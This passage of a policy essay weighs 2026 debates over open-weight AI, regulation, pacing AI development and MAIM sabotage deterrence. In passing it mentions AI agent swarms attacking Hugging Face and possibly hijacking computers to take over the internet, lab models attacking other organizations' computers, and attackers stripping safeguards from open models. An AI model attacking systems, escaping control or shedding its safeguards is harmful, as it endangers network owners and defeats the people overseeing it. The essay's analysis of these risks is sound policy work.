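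*w* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*

where *wₖ* is the set of weights from site *k*, *nₖ* is the amount of data there and *n* is the total. Suppose one site sets a particular weight at 0.2 and another, with three times as much data, sets it at 0.4. The shared model gets 0.35. The sites train again from there and repeat the process many times. Afterward, each country could adapt the result to its own languages and values.

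In the first trial, completed on September 1, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any training data. The AI Alliance calls this "a first result, not a finished answer". The trial suggests that the method works, but a frontier model would need vastly more computing power. LeCun told the UN audience he was secretly hoping for an investment crash that would leave cheap chips behind. The formula also creates a political difficulty, because a small language community has little influence on the average unless the partners agree to give its data extra weight. Keeping data local doesn't fully guarantee privacy either, because models can memorize parts of their training data.

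### The industry letter and outside scrutiny

Companies made a more commercial case in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. When the Trump administration considered restrictions, 25 companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and a16z. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

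The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, use cheaper models for simpler jobs, and avoid depending on one supplier. It asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". Many signatories stand to profit. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies rent them out.

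It also claims that openness may improve safety, because many outsiders can look for flaws and develop safeguards, as they do with open-source software. Outsiders can run tests on downloaded weights that a closed lab might not allow. But nobody fully understands a model's weights, and engineers can't read them line by line as they can source code.

In 2023, a16z claimed in evidence to Britain's House of Lords and in a letter to President Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose reasoning people can't inspect. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, later admitted that this was false. The argument for outside scrutiny doesn't depend on the claim, since testers can find faults in a system they don't fully understand. But lawmakers who believed it would have thought that open models were much easier to verify than they are.

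### Marginal risk and the nuclear analogy

The letter's signatories admit that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A release can't be undone, so waiting for harm could mean acting too late. The important question is therefore how much danger a release would add.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess this marginal risk. Researchers should identify a specific threat, then ask how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defenses work. They should then look for evidence of added danger, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. By this test, a model that repeats an alarming recipe from a library book adds little risk.

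How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose existing tools create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a new model raises it to 1.2%. Five such increases would double the original risk, but no single release would look responsible if each were compared only with the previous one.

Supporters of restrictions often compare AI with nuclear weapons. At a July 2023 Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-108*), Yoshua Bengio quoted Hinton's question, "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Andreessen had already rejected the comparison in his essay for a16z, because AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to come by. He is right that inspectors can't guard a downloaded file as they would a stock of plutonium, and AI has far more peaceful uses than a bomb. But the weapon in Hinton's question is easy to copy, which makes care before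 release more important. Training a leading model also takes scarce chips, so governments do have something physical to control.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

LeCun expects defenders to win in both biology and cybersecurity. He argues that a recipe for a bioweapon is relatively easy to get but that building the weapon is extremely hard, particularly for someone who wants to survive.

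Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from genetic material. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

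The result supports LeCun on the gap between knowing and doing, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a model from December 2026.

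Even if the danger is still small, biology seems a bad place to assume that defenders will win, because giving everyone the same model doesn't speed up vaccine factories. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed the same worry as Hendrycks and colleagues, that defenses would come far too late.

The case for openness is stronger in cybersecurity, where programmers can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws, and then fix them. LeCun says the defenders are "certainly" faster and more numerous. But experts warned CyberScoop that less skilled attackers may gain the most, because they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and use abilities they lacked.

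Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes the surge mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the average flaw is about as likely to be exploited as before. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, about twice as many as the same share would have given in 2025.

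The main problem for defenders seems to be repairing flaws rather than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. The list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. These figures don't separate open from closed models, so they can't show which kind helps attackers more. They do suggest that more models that find flaws won't help defenders much unless AI also speeds up repairs.

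### What can the United States restrict?

Kimi K3 makes American restrictions harder to justify. If attackers can already download a strong Chinese model, an American company that releases a weaker one adds almost no danger. Keeping it private would mainly push developers toward the Chinese alternative. Amodei himself opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

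Withholding weights is more useful when an American model is clearly stronger than anything available to download. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and defenders could use those months to fix software or prepare for new threats. Withholding the weights wouldn't keep the capability from criminals permanently, and a lasting limit would need China's agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to release the most dangerous weights, and Amodei says safety testing would have to be global to be effective.

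### LeCun's charge against Amodei

On November 22, 2026, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's testimony at the 2023 Senate hearing.

The GPT-2 example has some merit. OpenAI initially withheld the full model in 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research, for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with fake news. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), cites a Cornell test in which the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. A smaller version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72, so withholding the larger one can't have prevented much deception.

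Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony doesn't support the rest of the charge. He said there was room for small and medium-sized open models and that the risks of those already released were "relatively limited". He was worried about larger future ones and said that continuing to scale them up was "a very dangerous path", as Senator Blumenthal's office noted in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. He asked Congress for testing and auditing. He did expect serious biological risks within two or three years, but the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the early end of that forecast was too pessimistic.

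In the July 2026 statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open-weights models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy a rival model's abilities by training on its outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic would benefit from weaker competition. That doesn't show that he is insincere, just as Nvidia's profits don't show that the open letter is wrong.

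Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic would still ban everything that makes these models good. Whether that is fair depends on what regulators would test. Most small open models would pass a test for dangerous abilities, but if regulators required safeguards that users can't remove, a powerful open-weight model would probably fail however carefully its developer had trained it. The law would then work as a ban on releasing such models. Amodei points to new training methods that might make open models safer, but he doesn't claim that they will work.

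## Do the arguments hold against state control and sabotage between rival powers?

Accelerationists object to mandatory tests and pauses partly because they distrust the people who would run them. They think large companies will bend the rules in their own favor, and a government with power over AI will abuse that power.

### Does regulation protect incumbents?

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* that successful companies seek "regulatory capture", meaning laws that protect their position and that start-ups can't cope with. They say this usually leads to a government-enforced monopoly or cartel, and then to stagnation.

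David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In August 2026 he said that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses, and that models would queue for approval while China went ahead. The columnist who covered this for Fortune (2026) responded with computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, but admitted that this is less true since California passed an AI law.

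A permanent licensing system, such as the charters in the Sanders-Casar bill, is at real risk of capture by large companies, which can afford the lawyers and often know the regulators. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on the biggest developers, such as publishing the document that sets out how a model should behave. A temporary slowdown would also be a poor way for the leading company to protect itself, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. Meta and Nvidia, both large companies, are among the opponents of a slowdown.

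### Would China stop too?

Sacks's other main objection is that the United States would be slowing down alone. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, he complained of bans on new data centers and a push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Amodei, whom Sacks often criticizes, has accepted much of this objection. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

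But some people who make this argument also say that Chinese labs progress by copying American models. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that these claims seem to conflict. If China's progress depends on America's, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too.

That probably works only for a while. A lab that copies the leader can keep improving until it has caught up, and the makers of Kimi K3 clearly have skills of their own. If China is six months behind, the United States could stop for up to six months without falling behind, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement. So the China argument is strong against a long pause by one country but weak against a rule that requires a few days of paperwork from a company.

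### Would the Sanders-Casar bill ban existing AI?

Reason's complaint that the bill would outlaw AI already in use is hard to dismiss, because it rests on the sponsors' own description of today's models. The magazine adds that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

Casar's narrower bill would avoid some of these problems, and he thinks it could win Republican support. But lawmakers would still have to distinguish ordinary use of AI in research from self-improvement. METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's role in the research. People could disagree about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, in the bill's words. Reason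 has found a serious fault in the drafting, but lawmakers could fix much of it by redrafting, so it isn't an argument against every pause.

### The September dispute over pacing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, summarized their worry as intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research.

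Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. But he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

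He proposed three steps, and said that none of them meant halting training:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
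3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everyone complies.

Altman and Musk backed Amodei within hours, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability.

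Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agreed that each lab should look after its own safety. He said that labs already face "significant liability" and have the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace. Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further, saying that "the market forces are already there" and that he wanted no new laws. Huamani (2026) collected both responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

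Not all of these critics are accelerationists. Zuckerberg accepts that safety may require a lab to slow down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. Marcus opposes the Sanders-Casar bill but could accept a pause of several years.

### Can each company pace itself?

If each company sets its own pace, a lab that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. So even if every lab would prefer a slower race, they may all keep going. That is why the petition asked for government help. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the current race for market share and investment "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He also distrusts Amodei, whose company was winning that race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

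Liability doesn't solve this, because a company can't lose more than it has, and nobody could sue after an extinction. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If delaying a model removed a 1% chance of a $14 trillion disaster, the delay would be worth $140 billion to the world but only $14 billion to OpenAI's shareholders, who can lose at most the whole company. If the delay cost them $50 billion, they would have a financial reason to refuse it.

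Liability should work better for ordinary harms, such as a faulty medical product. The European Union will apply strict liability to software from December 9, 2026, so victims won't have to prove the maker was careless.

Companies sometimes take precautions alone. Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators before any law required them, and OpenAI said it would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Amodei (2026) agrees with Huang that market forces can help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a safety practice, other companies become more interested in it. But none of these steps required a lab to give up its place at the frontier. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models attacked other organizations' computers.

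For now, the companies mostly regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

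In November, Amodei wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can build it safely. But he wants a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. So the most prominent advocate of slowing down opposes a pause, as the accelerationists do, but disagrees with them that each company should set its own pace.

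### Nationalization and the fear of concentrated power

Sacks wrote in August that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". Zuckerberg similarly presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A government with sole control of superintelligence could watch and coerce its citizens, and might not need their cooperation to stay in power. Competition also lets customers and employees leave one company for another, which they couldn't do if a single state project did all the work.

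In March 2024, Andreessen used the unpopularity of state control as an argument in a quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen compared advanced AI to the atomic bomb, whose secrets Soviet spies stole from the Manhattan Project, and said American labs had the security of "Swiss cheese". He wrote, "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

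Andreessen didn't want the state to take over AI. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he meant to show the folly of closed development and to criticize "AI authoritarians" such as Khosla. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons should want it nationalized. People who reject nationalization should therefore stop making the comparison and using it to defend secrecy.

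This is a good challenge to people who want a private company to control a technology they compare to nuclear weapons. But nationalization isn't the only alternative to openness. Private companies run nuclear power plants under strict licenses. If AI labs' security is poor, a government could require them to guard their weights better without owning them. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends strict security but opposes a Manhattan Project for AI.

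In June 2026, the US government showed how much it can control AI labs without owning them. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on July 1. The National Security Agency had found them useful, according to Techdirt. The government also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

LeCun thought the restriction used advanced models as a tool of power but expected it to have little effect, TechCentral.ie reported. He considers the closed nature of American models a fundamental flaw and says that open Chinese models encourage developers to build on them. Sacks warned that restricting access would undermine Trump's own AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

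Andreessen seems to have said nothing publicly in the weeks after the order. In 2024, he and Horowitz had said they supported Trump partly because he promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote on June 29 that Trump had since imposed "a much dumber and much worse version" of what they had accused Biden of doing, and that their response was "crickets". Masnick concluded that they had wanted access and power all along. A few weeks of silence can't establish a motive, and they may have objected in private. Their firm also signed the July letter against premature restrictions on open weights. But Masnick is right to call the silence inconsistent, because Andreessen had warned about this kind of state control.

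The order supports the accelerationists' fear of arbitrary power, since the government took away a product people were using and soon gave it back. It also shows that stopping an American lab is fairly easy, so the hard part of a pause is getting other countries to stop.

### Would a race with China invite sabotage?

Verdon published his notes on effective accelerationism in 2022 and Andreessen his manifesto in 2023, before anyone had proposed MAIM, so we can only infer how they would answer it. They would presumably dislike a plan in which governments limit AI development and attack data centers that exceed the limit. But their objection wouldn't prevent the attacks, which "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts even if nobody adopts it as a policy.

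The race that many accelerationists want may provoke rival powers to commit sabotage. Andreessen and Horowitz call for "American technology supremacy" and say that it supports American military dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that other states could see a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Andreessen wants to go faster to prevent Chinese dominance, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, going faster makes sabotage more likely, and the race could end with damaged data centers instead of an American victory.

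Accelerationists could reply that they want a commercial lead, not world domination. In August 2025, Sacks said that five American companies were competing vigorously and that no single model dominated, though he added that this could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). But Beijing may not see five American companies as separate powers, especially now that Washington has shown how quickly it can give one of them orders.

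### Could open weights make sabotage less likely?

Open release is a better reply, though this too is an inference. A state has little reason to attack a project that won't leave it far behind. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If China expects to follow closely, perhaps by stealing weights, it may see no need for sabotage. If American companies published their weights, China wouldn't have to steal them to keep up.

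But this would work only if companies released their best models quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Altman on the possibility of "a decade's worth of research in a year". At that speed, a model released six months late would leave a rival behind by five years of research at today's pace. Rivals would be most afraid at that point, and companies and governments would be least willing to give their work away.

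Access to the same model weights doesn't make countries equally powerful either. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, and Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind. So open release could reduce China's fear without removing it.

Publishing the weights would also give them to terrorists and criminals, whom threats of sabotage barely deter. States also have a motive for sabotage that open weights don't remove, which is the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. Open weights may increase that fear by letting more groups try to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival powers to have similar abilities but want to keep the most dangerous ones from everyone else, which isn't possible if the weights are public.

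### Would MAIM work?

Critics of MAIM have questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, argue that a state that gives in loses its AI program, which is about all it would lose in an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, agrees that sabotage costs too little to stop a determined rival. If stopping is worth nothing to the state, it gains by racing whenever

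(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

where *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *V* is the value of winning, and *L* is what the attack costs the state beyond the project itself. If sabotage works 90% of the time, racing still pays when *V* is more than nine times *L*. World domination might easily be worth nine times as much as some ruined buildings. A harsher attack would raise *L*, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

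Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. A negotiated slowdown would also give the rival more reason to stop, since the other side would stop too. MAIM therefore looks more promising as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

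Another objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Delaney, who doesn't endorse every objection he collects, notes that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond.

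Their line has become harder to see since they wrote in 2025. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own AI tool, and Amodei says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Such research is not yet fully autonomous, but it could become so without any obvious break. Abecassis warns that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years.

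States also have to know what their rivals are doing. Rehman and colleagues fear that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, warns that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. That is fair, but a policy that treats sabotage as legitimate may make a nervous government quicker to use it.

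MAIM also depends on the poor security that Andreessen mocked. Hendrycks and Khoja list lax security as one reason sabotage is feasible. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM might not want labs to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who could see less might turn to missiles. Christiano's proposal to pause until labs can protect their secrets would instead encourage stronger security.

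Escalation is the most serious worry. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defense against a state that is trying to dominate all others. They want governments to begin with mild measures so that both sides have time to negotiate. Yet China might hold back for fear of American retaliation, or the United States might think China was bluffing and keep going.

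Delaney puts rough numbers on all this. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses, but accelerationists calling for a race can't reasonably ignore a one-in-four chance, and nobody can rely on MAIM to prevent a race at those odds. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not a country favors MAIM, because governments would need verification to enforce any agreement to pause.
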